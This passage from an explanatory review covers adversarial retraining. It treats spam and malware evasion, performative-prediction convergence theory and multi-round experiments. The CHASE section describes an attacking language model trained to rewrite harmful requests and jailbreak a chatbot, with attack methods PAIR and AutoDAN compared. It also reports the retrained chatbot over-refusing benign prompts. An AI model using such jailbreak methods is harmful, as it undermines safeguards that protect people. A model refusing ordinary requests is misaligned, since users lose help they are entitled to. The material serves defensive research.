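In the model, the attacker responds fully in every round, but real spammers don't all react at once. If only 40% of messages change in each round, the feature that averages 0.5 falls to 0.1 and keeps its positive weight. Its sign would flip only if more than half the messages changed. Without a full response, then, non-robust weights don't have to flip, and the proof of non-convergence fails. The size of the defender's update also matters. When Balcan and colleagues took just one small training step per round, alternating training resisted attacks about as well as the method that anticipates them.

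In the model, the attacker can also alter legitimate mail, which a spammer usually can't do. If only the spam changes, its average has to pass −0.5, the average of legitimate mail, before the feature's association with spam reverses. With ε at 1, the two averages become equal, and the feature no longer helps distinguish spam from legitimate mail. The filter then ignores the feature, the spammer stops disguising it, and the filter starts using it again after the next retraining. So the filter can still oscillate between using a feature and ignoring it, as might happen with "cheap".

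A second premise is that the classifier trains only on the latest attacks. Suppose instead that it keeps the original data and adds an equal batch from every round. In the one-feature example, the feature's average over all the spam so far starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 after the first attack. The filter then ignores the feature, so the attacker leaves it alone and the average rises to 0.17. The next values are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.07. The swings shrink, and the weight approaches its equilibrium value of zero. Keeping old data removes the endless cycle in this example, much as RAD's store of alterations guarantees that RAD stops. Many deployed systems keep old data, and the result of Balcan and colleagues applies most directly to systems that train on a short window of recent data.

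The third premise is that the operator knows the attacker's limit, ε. The weights flip whether or not the operator knows ε, but the operator needs to know it to find the equilibrium. If the operator thinks ε is 0.4 when it is really 1, a feature that averages 0.5 looks robust, but the attacker can still exploit it. If the operator thinks ε is 2.5, it would discard even the feature that averages 2. Without a known limit, the equilibrium still exists, but the operator can't rely on the robustness guarantee.

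Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, doubt that alternating updates settle permanently in network security. They studied detectors for the traffic between infected computers and the people controlling them. When the attacker looked for the smallest change that would evade the detector, a single retraining could, in favourable conditions, make later attacks by the same method largely fail. But they argue that real attackers need not keep changes small, because encryption, compression and freely available software let them reshape their traffic with almost no effort. They think a settled state is unlikely to last against such attackers, though they did not measure this.

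They suggest that defenders might end up blocking all traffic outside narrow, changing ranges of approved behaviour, an outcome they call "Whitelisting Hell". They also point out that the contest isn't *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's loss isn't always the other's gain. Both sides want the network to keep running, since an attacker who visibly disrupts it may provoke a shutdown. Attackers therefore have a reason to hold back, which the model of Balcan and colleagues leaves out.

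### Training against the next attack

One way out of the cycle is to train against the attack that the new classifier will provoke, instead of the one its predecessor provoked. For a linear classifier this is straightforward, because the attacker's best response always lowers the score of spam by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Balcan and colleagues put that response directly into the training objective:

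average of max(0, 1 − y × score + ε × sum of absolute weights) + (λ/2) × sum of squared weights

They call this *optimal adversarial training*. When ε is 1, a feature that averages 0.5 in spam adds 0.5w to the average score with a positive weight w, but the attacker then subtracts w, for a net loss of 0.5w. A negative weight lowers the score even more, so the best weight is zero. A feature that averages 2 adds 2w and loses w, so it is worth using. Training therefore gives zero weight to every non-robust feature without any alternation.

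In the test on handwritten digits, this method classified about 80% of images correctly under attack by the tenth round, compared with 20% for alternating training. Under a stronger attack, the figures were about 50% and 0%. Both methods failed completely under the strongest attack.

In a test on artificial data, one strong feature was right 70% of the time and 2,000 weak ones were very accurate together. Alternating training produced a classifier that got every unaltered example right but every attacked example wrong. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% accuracy on both. Giving up 30 points of accuracy on unaltered examples makes sense only if the operator expects many attacks. Optimal adversarial training also needs a formula for the attacker's best response, which generally doesn't exist for neural networks.

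When no formula gives the attacker's best response, the defender can search for it. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) treats malware detection as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The inner optimisation finds the attacker's best alteration of each file against a given detector, and the outer one chooses the detector that does best once the attacker has responded.

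The researchers approximate the solution by alternating attacks and retraining. An automated tool called MAB-malware tries changes that should leave a program working, such as adding harmless content or renaming sections, until the detector classifies it as benign. They add the files that evade detection to the original data and all earlier attacks, train a new detector, and run the tool on the original malware again. Although the objective accounts for the next attack, the procedure trains on past ones. Its results are therefore better evidence for accumulating attacks, as RAD does, than for optimal adversarial training.

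The researchers tested the method on three malware families. The table gives the share of test malware that evaded the detector after a fresh attack on it.

| Malware family | No retraining | One retraining | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but did almost nothing for DCRat. For DCRat, the tool produced 155 successful files in each of three rounds and then none. For Strab, the counts in successive rounds were 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1. An operator who stopped at 25 would have thought the attacks were nearly defeated, but the next round produced another 99 successful files.

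Accuracy on unaltered files stayed the same for Mokes and rose for the other two families. But each family had only 250 malicious and 250 harmless files in total, and the 1.9% evasion rate for Strab is consistent with one evasion among 53 files. That evasion took 3,118 queries, compared with an average of 31 before retraining. Jurečková and colleagues describe the final state as an approximate Nash equilibrium. This holds only for the changes that MAB-malware can make and find, because the same tool generated the attacks for both training and testing. They also tested only one type of classifier, a random forest.

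### Averaging over past opponents

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side responds to the opponent's whole record instead of the last move. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that when both sides follow this rule in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, the average of each side's moves approaches an equilibrium. The filter that kept every batch followed the rule by training on the attacker's whole history, but the attacker still responded only to the filter's latest version.

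In that example the filter settled, but in other games only the average of its choices does. Suppose a spammer can send either a sales pitch or a bare link, and the filter can block only one of them without blocking too much legitimate mail. If the filter always blocks the type that came last, the spammer switches each time and always gets through. In fictitious play, the filter blocks whichever type the spammer has sent more often, and the spammer sends whichever type the filter has blocked less often.

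If both sides start with the pitch and keep their last choice when the counts are tied, the filter blocks the pitch for 3 rounds, the link for 10, and then the pitch for 18. Over time, the filter blocks each type in about half the rounds, but the runs keep getting longer. In every round, it blocks one type and lets the other through.

Updating more gradually doesn't necessarily make play settle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a large family of learning rules called *follow the regularized leader*. Each player keeps a running total of how well every option would have done so far, and gradually shifts towards the options with the highest totals. In a zero-sum game, average play under these rules approaches equilibrium. But if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options with some probability, actual play almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to where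 it started. The players circle the equilibrium without getting closer because one measure of their distance from it stays constant.

If the only equilibrium is a single fixed move for each player, the same rules converge to it. In intermediate cases, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and may then cycle among the rest. These results are for a model in which both sides adjust continuously, whereas an operator deploys new filters in separate steps. Still, even if a filter's average over many rounds has settled, an operator can't conclude that the filter itself has.

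### Choosing a classifier at random

When only the average settles, the operator can deploy the average by choosing at random, for each message, which filter to apply. Suppose a sales pitch that gets through is worth 10 to the spammer and a bare link is worth 6. If the operator always blocks the pitch, the spammer can send links and get 6 per message. If the operator instead blocks the pitch with probability b and the link otherwise, a pitch is worth 10(1 − b) on average and a link 6b. These are equal when b is 0.625, and the spammer then averages 3.75 per message with either type, so they gain nothing by switching even if they know the probabilities.

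Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, for classifiers in general, no single classifier and single attack can form an equilibrium if the attacker incurs a penalty for altering inputs. A spammer who faces such a penalty alters only the spam that is close enough to the boundary to cross it. This leaves no spam in the zone just on the spam side of the boundary, so a filter retrained on the result does best to treat that zone as legitimate. The spammer can then avoid the penalty by sending the original messages unaltered. The old attack is no longer the best one, and the same happens after every retraining. Balcan and colleagues do find an equilibrium because their attacker alters every message without penalty, even when doing so makes no difference to the outcome.

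Pinot and colleagues prove that, against such an attacker, any single classifier does worse in the worst case than some random mixture of classifiers. To build a mixture, they combine the original classifier with a second one trained on the best attack against the first. On CIFAR-10, their mixture classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks.

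That improvement disappeared under a better attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the standard attack follows the average of the two classifiers' errors and may end up at a point between them that fools neither, so they designed an attack that works on the classifiers one at a time. In one test, a mixture built by the recipe scored 61.1% under the standard attack but only 40.7% under theirs, compared with 45.7% for the single classifier. The mixture also did worse than the single classifier with the four other network designs they tried. These results don't refute the theorem, which assumes that the attacker is penalized for alterations and that the second classifier is an exact best response.

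A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps against an attacker who pays nothing. Let r₁ and r₂ be their error rates under attack. Let s be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same alteration. Mixing helps only if s is greater than the difference between r₁ and r₂. The best mixture then uses each classifier half the time, and its error rate under attack is

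(r₁ + r₂ − s) / 2

If two filters have error rates of 30% and 40% and s is 20%, the mixture gets 25% wrong, which is better than either. If s is only 5%, the mixture gets 32.5% wrong, so the operator does better using the first filter alone.

This explains why the earlier mixture failed. Its second classifier had an error rate of 100% under attack, while the single classifier in the 2022 test had 54.3%, so mixing would have helped only if s exceeded 45.7%. The attacker could fool the first classifier on only 54.3% of images, and on at least 84% of those, the alteration that fooled it would have had to fail against the second. Attacks usually carry over between classifiers too well for that, which is also why the models in a pool often fail together.

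Random choice also does little against an attacker who can resend the same input, as Goodfellow pointed out. If two filters each block the version of a jailbreak that the other passes, an attacker who sends one version ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting it through at least once. Randomly assigning each account one filter and keeping it there would prevent this, unless the attacker has several accounts.

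## How strong a reaction makes retraining unstable

In the feature-flipping game, the attacker reverses every alteration as soon as a weight changes sign. Retraining may settle if attackers react less strongly, and the theory of *performative prediction* deals with how mild the reaction has to be. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study models that change the data their successors learn from. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer will default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The researchers count fraud detection as another case, because fraudsters adapt to the detector in use.

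### The convergence condition

The theory uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move when the classifier changes. If ε is 0.5, changing the weights by a distance of 1 moves the data points by at most 0.5 on average. (In the flipping game, ε stood for the attacker's limit instead.)
- *Strong convexity*, γ, measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum. At a distance d from the minimum, the loss is higher by at least γd²/2.
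- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change by 1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated full retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

If the weights of two classifiers differ by 1, the data they provoke differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the two training losses differ by at most εβ. Each slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the two minima lie at most εβ/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two classifiers, including the distance from a classifier to the stable point, by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, seven rounds reduce the distance to the stable point to less than a hundredth of its initial value. If it is 0.9, that takes 44 rounds.

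Beyond the limit, retraining may or may not converge. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found a case in which the distance shrinks no faster than the theorem guarantees, so no better rate can hold for all cases. But particular systems can tolerate much stronger reactions. Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with the records of 18,357 borrowers, who could alter three of their ten features to look creditworthy, and γ/β was below 0.03. When Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) adapted this simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, retraining still converged at an ε of 25. With a strong enough reaction, though, the classifiers of Perdomo and colleagues swung back and forth.

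### Stable is not the same as best

Retraining leaves a stable classifier unchanged, but another classifier might make fewer mistakes on the data that its own deployment would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The two are equal when θ is 0.25, so a forecast of 75% is stable, with an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% is inaccurate, since the true chance is then 77%, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

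Plain retraining can't find this better forecast, because it treats the latest data as fixed. Finding it requires a model of the reaction, like the one in optimal adversarial training. When ε is small compared with γ, the stable and best classifiers are close together, so the operator loses little by using the stable one.

### A one-number model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A filter gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and blocks those above a threshold. When the threshold is low, spammers turn to other tricks, and retraining raises it to spare legitimate mail. When it is high, they come back, and retraining lowers it. Suppose full retraining sets

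next threshold = 10 − 1.5 × present threshold

A threshold of 4 is stable because retraining returns 4 again. But if the filter starts at 5, retraining takes it to 2.5, then 6.25, 0.625 and 9.06. Each step multiplies the distance from 4 by 1.5. The next value would be below zero, the bottom of the scale, so the filter ends up alternating between 0 and 10, blocking almost everything one round and nothing the next. If retraining minimises squared error, γ/β is 1 here and the sensitivity is 1.5.

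Suppose the operator moves the threshold only halfway to the value that retraining recommends. The threshold goes from 5 to 3.75, then to 4.06 and 3.98. Moving a share s of the way each time multiplies the distance from 4 by 1 − 2.5s, so the threshold settles at 4 if s is below 80%. A share of 40% would bring it to 4 in one step, though a real operator wouldn't know to choose that share.

Partial updates work here because the spammers' reaction pushes the threshold back. If the reaction reinforced each change, so that retraining set the threshold to 1.5 times the present one minus 2, the threshold would drift from 5 to 5.5 and then to 6.25. Moving only half way to the retrained value each time would slow the drift, to 5.25 and then 5.56, but wouldn't stop it. Perdomo and colleagues allow for reactions in either direction, and their guarantee for small training steps requires stricter conditions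 than the one for full retraining. They leave open whether small steps are less safe in the worst case or whether a better proof would remove the difference.

Penalising large outputs during training can also damp the oscillation. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, for models of this form, retraining with a penalty of strength δ converges exactly when the reaction is weaker than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, each new threshold is 5 minus 0.75 times the present one. The threshold then settles at 2.86, whereas partial updates lead to the original stable value of 4.

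### When attackers react late

Spammers may need time to notice a new version and change their messages. Suppose they always react to the previous version, and the operator moves 70% of the way each round. Without the lag, the threshold goes from 5 to 3.25, 4.56, 3.58 and 4.32, and the swings die out. With the lag, it goes from 5 to 3.25, 2.73, 4.41, 5.46, 4.01 and 2.47. Retraining lowers the threshold a second time, from 3.25 to 2.73, because the new data still reflect spammers' reaction to 5. After that, the swings grow by about 2.5% a round.

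The longer the lag, the smaller the updates have to be:

| Lag in rounds | Share of the way the operator can move before the threshold stops settling |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One | 67% |
| Two | 53% |
| Three | 43% |

Stability depends on the lag in retraining rounds, not in days. If spammers take six days to react, an operator who starts retraining every two days instead of every six raises the lag from one round to three. Moving halfway at each update is safe with a lag of one round but not with a lag of three, so retraining more often may require smaller updates. Slow labelling has the same effect as slow spammers, because the operator trains on reactions to an old version of the classifier. Faster labelling therefore makes larger updates safer.

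A trigger that ignores small differences doesn't prevent the instability. Suppose the operator retrains only when the recommended threshold differs from the current one by at least 1. With no lag, if each update moves the threshold 70% of the way to the recommended one, updates stop at a threshold of 4.32, which avoids some unnecessary retraining. With full retraining, the first difference is 2.5 and later ones are larger, so the trigger keeps firing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a similar rule as standard practice, where retraining stops once the weights change by less than a set amount. Such a rule works if the changes are already shrinking.

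Brown and colleagues prove that full retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, even when the population is divided into groups that react to the latest classifier, the one before it, and so on. Similarly, in the one-number model, a lag of one round slows convergence but doesn't prevent it when the reaction is weaker than 1. Lag is harmful when the reaction is stronger than 1 and the operator depends on partial updates to keep the loop stable.

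Memory, where new data depend on the previous data as well as on the classifier, is more harmful than delay. It would arise if spammers revised last week's messages instead of writing new ones. In another of their examples, memory halves the sensitivity that retraining can tolerate. With ε at 0.6, each change in the classifier is 0.6 times the previous one without memory and 1.2 times with it.

The operator can also wait for everyone to react before retraining, and a minimum interval between updates may create this wait as a side effect. In Brown and colleagues' simulation with three groups, waiting three rounds reduced the number of retrainings when the reaction was weak or moderate, but convergence always took longer overall.

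### Reactions that jump

Sensitivity has a finite limit only if small changes in the classifier cause small changes in the data. A classifier with a cutoff can easily violate this condition. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

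*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that a mixed population can have a similar effect. A lender accepts applicants whose score reaches a threshold. Some applicants know the threshold and raise their score exactly to it if the effort is worthwhile, while the others never adapt. A stable threshold exists if everyone adapts or nobody does, but with any mixture there is none, and retraining swings between a low threshold and a high one.

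The applicants who adapt leave a gap just below the threshold and form a crowd exactly on it. While most of the crowd is unqualified, retraining moves the threshold just above it, and the applicants follow. As the threshold rises, fewer unqualified people can reach it, until accepting the crowd gives the lender a smaller loss than rejecting it. Once the lender accepts the crowd, the only people left below the threshold are those who didn't adapt. The original threshold is best for them, so retraining returns to it and the climb begins again. The system is stable if everyone adapts, but the swing is widest when almost everyone does, so a handful of people who don't adapt can make the threshold swing almost as far as possible.

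Jagadeesan and colleagues then assume that each person misjudges the threshold by a random amount. This spreads out the crowd and fills in the gap, so stable points exist again, even in a mixed population. In their simulation, this noise greatly reduced the swings. The more people's guesses vary, the less a small change in the threshold can change the data. For smooth, strongly convex losses, enough noise brings the sensitivity within the limit set by Perdomo and colleagues, so retraining converges.

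Real behaviour is often noisy. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya in which an app paid people if it guessed that they had high incomes. People who saw the app's exact rule mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, while those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. On New York's school exit exams, by contrast, scores bunched just above the pass mark because teachers knew the mark and could adjust grades. The bunching disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. A spammer with a test mailbox, or malware authors with a tool that searches for evasions automatically, probably resemble the teachers more than the app's users. Hiding exact scores from outsiders might make attackers' adjustments less precise, and so make retraining steadier.

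### Averaging over past rounds

Using older data damps the loop too. Khorsandi and colleagues trained each version on the average of the last two rounds' data. In their version of the theory, which measures changes in the data differently, this raises the limit on the reaction from 1 to about 1.155. Averaging helps more in the one-number model, because successive swings go in opposite directions and partly cancel. In that model, full retraining on two rounds of data settles for any reaction weaker than 2, including 1.5.

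Training on all the data collected so far damped the oscillation in the feature-flipping game, and it also makes the threshold settle in the one-number model, however strong the reaction is. The threshold starts at 5 and moves to 2.5, 4.38, 4.06 and 4.02. The updates shrink because each new round has less weight in training, but this also makes the filter respond more slowly to new attacks.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend this idea to reactions of any kind, including ones that jump. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, training on all past outcomes gives predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, which approach one half. One half still isn't stable by itself, because it provokes an outcome of 0. What Farina and Perdomo prove stable is a mixture in which the operator picks one of the past versions at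 random for each prediction. On the data this mixture provokes, no single classifier would do noticeably better. After T rounds of this example, the possible improvement in average loss is at most

(ln T + 1) / T

which is 0.056 after 100 rounds, on a scale where the worst possible error costs 1.

For a spam filter, the mixture would include early versions that spammers had already beaten. Stability means only that retraining on the resulting mail would not improve the filter, and a lot of spam might still get through. As with other random mixtures, spammers could also resend a message until it reached a version that let it through.

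The method also needs many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d × ln(1/a), where d is the number of weights and a is the accepted shortfall from perfect stability. They prove that when a is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. A filter with 1,000 weights and a shortfall of 0.01 would still need several thousand deployments, and they note that even a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year.

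### Several operators and the same attackers

Spammers usually write to customers of many mail providers. When one provider changes its filter, the spam that reaches the others changes too, and the others' next filters then change the spam that reaches the first. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied several learners that all predict the same outcome, which moves away from their forecasts. One example is hedge funds forecasting a price that their own trades affect.

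In their simulation, each learner divides a total weight of 1 between two features. If all start alike and p is the weight on the first feature, one update gives

next p = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(u(p − 0.7)))

where u = 20η(1 + L), η is the update rate and L is the learners' combined influence on the outcome. The stable value is 0.7. With small update rates p converges to it. With η at 0.05 and L at 14, p goes from 0.2 to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and never settles into a pattern. Piliouras and Yu prove that such systems can be chaotic in a strict sense: there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again.

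Under the formula, each update multiplies a small deviation from 0.7 by 1 − 0.21u, so 0.7 is stable only while u is below about 9.5. At an update rate of 0.05, the combined influence can be up to 8.5. If each learner has an influence of 1, eight can settle at 0.7, and a ninth makes it unstable. Halving the update rate would make it stable again, even with 14 learners. But Piliouras and Yu prove that, at any fixed rate, enough combined influence leads to chaos. A single learner with enough influence can also cause it.

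The number of operators matters less if influence runs only one way. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) records in a table how far a change in each learner's model can move every learner's next one. Suppose a change of 1 in either of two mail providers' filters moves that provider's next version by up to 0.3 and the other's by up to 0.6. If both filters change by 1, each next version moves by at most 0.9, so the disturbance shrinks and retraining converges. With a third provider like them, the limit rises to 1.5 and convergence is no longer guaranteed. But if a small provider's filter moves by 5 for each unit of change in a large one's and has no effect on it, retraining still converges, because the disturbance never gets back to its source.

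Mahrous and Di Pietro also construct systems, just beyond the limit, in which learners who see only their own data keep losing accuracy for a long time, whatever retraining rule they use. Providers could avoid some of this loss by sharing data or coordinating updates, but the paper's model allows neither.

### Attackers who invent new inputs

All the basic convergence results assume that deploying the same classifier twice produces the same data. Spammers aren't that consistent. They may respond to a filter that blocks "cheap" by writing "che4p" the first time it is deployed and by putting the text inside images the next. Piliouras and Yu's model fits spam even less well, because it lets the learners affect only the outcome, while spammers change a message's features and not its label.

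Hardt relaxes the assumption by letting both the reaction and the rest of the data change over time. If the reaction always stays below the limit, the influence of the starting classifier still fades at a steady rate, but the classifier may never settle because its target keeps moving. In the one-number model with half-way updates and no lag, suppose a new trick moves the stable threshold from 4 to 6. The filter starts 2 away from the new threshold and is 0.125 away after two rounds. It can keep up if new tricks arrive every ten rounds, but not if they arrive every round.

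The theory models a new trick as a change in the values of features the filter already uses, so it doesn't cover tricks such as image spam, which a filter can catch only with new features. It also requires a strongly convex loss. A logistic filter with a penalty on large weights meets this requirement, but a neural network generally doesn't.

Even where the theory applies, an operator has to know how strong the reaction is. Perdomo and colleagues and Brown and colleagues used real credit records but invented the borrowers' reactions, and Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to verify this sensitivity in practice. Some real evidence suggests that reactions can jump. Farina and Perdomo report that Wisconsin schools gave extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff, and that actual graduation rates changed abruptly at that point. None of these studies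 measured how strongly spammers, malware authors or jailbreakers react to a retrained classifier.

Hardt proposes a way to estimate the reaction from three successive versions. In the one-number model these are 5, 2.5 and 6.25. Dividing the second change, +3.75, by the first, −2.5, gives a reaction of −1.5. The constant is then 2.5 + 1.5 × 5 = 10 and the stable value is 10/2.5 = 4, so the operator could move straight to 4. But if a new trick raises the constant to 12 before the third version, that version is 8.25. The operator would then estimate a reaction of −2.3 and a stable value of 4.24, when the true figures are −1.5 and 4.8. The operator could repeat the estimate over later rounds to check whether the reaction is steady enough to rely on.

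## What experiments over many rounds show

To observe how attackers react to each new version of a classifier, researchers have an attacker and a classifier take turns for several rounds. The attacker is either a program or a group of paid workers. In some of these experiments the classifier fails again after every update, and in others it steadily improves. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured and when they measured it.

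### Measuring a whole loop

Suppose a spammer sends 200 messages a day and switches to a new trick every ten days. Each retrained filter catches 99% of the messages that use the current trick. If the operator takes seven days to deploy the retrained filter, 1,400 messages get through before the update and 6 after it. With a two-day delay, 400 get through before the update and 16 after it. A test run just after each update shows a 99% catch rate in both cases, although the slower operator lets through more than three times as much spam.

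For rounds of T days, the harm in one round is

a × [R × m₁ + (T − R) × m₂]

where a is the number of attacks a day, R is the response time, and m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates before and after the update. Adding up the rounds gives the cumulative harm. For the slower operator, halving m₂ would stop 3 more messages per campaign, while deploying a day sooner would stop 198.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, recommend streaming tests for defences that adapt. In such a test, inputs keep arriving while the attacker and the defence both change, and the tester tracks the detection rate, the cumulative harm and how useful the system remains to legitimate users. A fixed test set can't measure these. Wang and Luan also point out that defenders often learn late whether an attack succeeded, so a realistic test should delay the labels.

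A filter that blocks all mail does no harm by this measure, so the tester also needs the false positive rate for each round. The tester should also record how new versions of the filter handle old attacks.

After the last round, the tester should freeze the filter and train a new attacker against it. The attacker from the earlier rounds may have settled on one kind of attack, and the filter may have learned to stop only that kind. The tester should also state how many tries the new attacker gets, because almost any filter looks good against an attacker that stops early.

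### Collapse and recovery

In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017), retraining the detector gave no lasting protection against MalGAN, a neural network that disguises malware. The detector classifies each program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. MalGAN has access only to the detector's verdicts on programs. It trains a second network to imitate those verdicts, then uses that network to work out which extra function calls would make the malware look harmless. It only adds calls, because removing one might stop the malware from working.

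A random forest caught 95% of the test malware before MalGAN disguised it and 0.2% afterwards. Hu and Tan retrained the forest on disguised malware, and it then caught all of it. After they retrained MalGAN against the new forest, the forest caught none. They alternated these two steps ten times and got the same result every time. MalGAN needed about 40 passes through its training data to evade the original forest, but only one to evade a retrained forest.

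Testing the detector only after each update would have produced ten perfect scores. In practice, each score would have held only until the attacker obtained the new version and retrained. Hu and Tan note that the vendor is slower to retrain than the attacker because it must first collect and label many disguised samples.

But MalGAN's task was unusually easy, because it edited lists of features without having to produce a working program, and it could add any of the 160 calls. A detector whose malware score could not fall when a program made extra calls would have resisted this attack, probably with some loss of accuracy. When Jurečková and colleagues used a tool that alters actual program files, and kept all earlier attacks in the training data, the tool almost stopped finding evasions after a few rounds. The ten collapses are therefore best read as showing what happens when evasions are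 easy to make and nearly unlimited.

Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used several attackers and trained them to differ. Each attacker altered malicious network packets and earned a reward for getting them past an intrusion detector. It also earned a bonus equal to

similarity to its own past changes − average similarity to the other attackers' changes

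After each attack, a defending program chose how to update the detector. It could learn from new data as it arrived, ask analysts to label a limited number of packets, train in a way that limits forgetting, or use self-labelling. The program scored 10 points whenever accuracy was above a target. Below the target, it scored 50 times the gain in accuracy minus 10 times the share of the training data it used, so a gain of two percentage points offset the penalty for using a tenth of the data.

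Four attackers in turn cut the detector's accuracy to 89%, 35%, 7% and 4%. Retraining after each attack raised it to 98%, 92%, 88% and 92%. The low figures probably cover only the altered packets, because accuracy on altered and ordinary traffic together was still 45% after the fourth attack. Comparing 4% with 92% therefore exaggerates the recovery, but the detector missed nearly everything the last two attackers sent.

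Rivas and Piplai also let each attacker stay for three rounds before the next one took over, to see whether the detector would specialise in one attacker's style and then fail against another's. The table compares the detector's accuracy after each attack in the first six rounds of that run with its accuracy in a run where a new attacker arrived every round.

| Round | Same attacker for three rounds | New attacker every round |
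|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 36.7% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Changing the attacker seems to have made little difference, since the two columns never differ by more than about eight points, though Rivas and Piplai suggest that long exposure to one attacker may have made the detector overfit. The limit on how much each feature could change mattered more. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 made almost no difference, but the attacks were generally weaker at much lower limits. At 0.001, accuracy after the four attacks was 90%, 99%, 75% and 8%.

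The two columns may be so similar because each round brought new traffic, some of it easier to disguise. Whatever the reason, training on past attacks didn't protect this detector from the next one. The experiment is much weaker evidence that variety among the attackers caused the damage, because it had no comparison run without the bonus for being different. The attackers also altered the numbers the detector works on, and some of those changes may not be possible in real packets.

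### When the improvement slows down

In other experiments, the attacks do less harm each round, but the improvement gets smaller each time. This flattening could mean that few attacks still work, that the attacker is too weak to find the attacks that still work, or that the classifier has learned all it can from the information it receives.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between an attacking language model and a chatbot, retraining the chatbot itself instead of a separate classifier. The attacker received no examples of jailbreaks and had to learn by trial and error how to rewrite harmful requests. It received no reward if the chatbot refused or if the answer no longer served the original request. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to refuse the rewrites that had worked.

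They tested each version with five other attack methods that they had kept out of training, and scored every answer as

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. A fully convincing and specific harmful answer scores 1, and one rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25. The average score was 0.479 before any retraining, then 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115. The last improvement was about 43% of the one before. If later ones shrank at the same rate, the score would level off at about 0.08.

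The average combines very different scores for different attacks. After the third round, the chatbot was much less safe against PAIR, which rewrites a request after seeing the chatbot refuse it, than against AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation. PAIR still scored 0.218 and 0.278 on the two sets of harmful requests, while AutoDAN scored only 0.085 and 0.035.

The attacker trained alongside the chatbot also had mixed results. It avoided a refusal in 51% of attempts in the first round and 76% in the third, but the answers it obtained became much less convincing, falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Counting refusals alone would therefore make the chatbot seem to be getting worse, even though the attacker's overall score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then only slightly, to 0.22. In the third round, the chatbot improved mainly against the other attack methods.

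Some of the improvement made the chatbot less useful for harmless requests. After the first round, it refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. It answered 8% of safe questions set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues report these results only for the first round, so it's unclear how much of the later improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

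*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) gives a clearer example of a classifier running short of information. A censor uses the classifier to identify encrypted connections from their first 30 packets and block forbidden services. The evader pads and delays packets to make a forbidden service look like a particular permitted one, such as video streaming. In each round, Wu and colleagues trained a new evader from scratch and then a new classifier. The classifier's training set contained the original traffic and an equal amount of disguised traffic from the latest round only.

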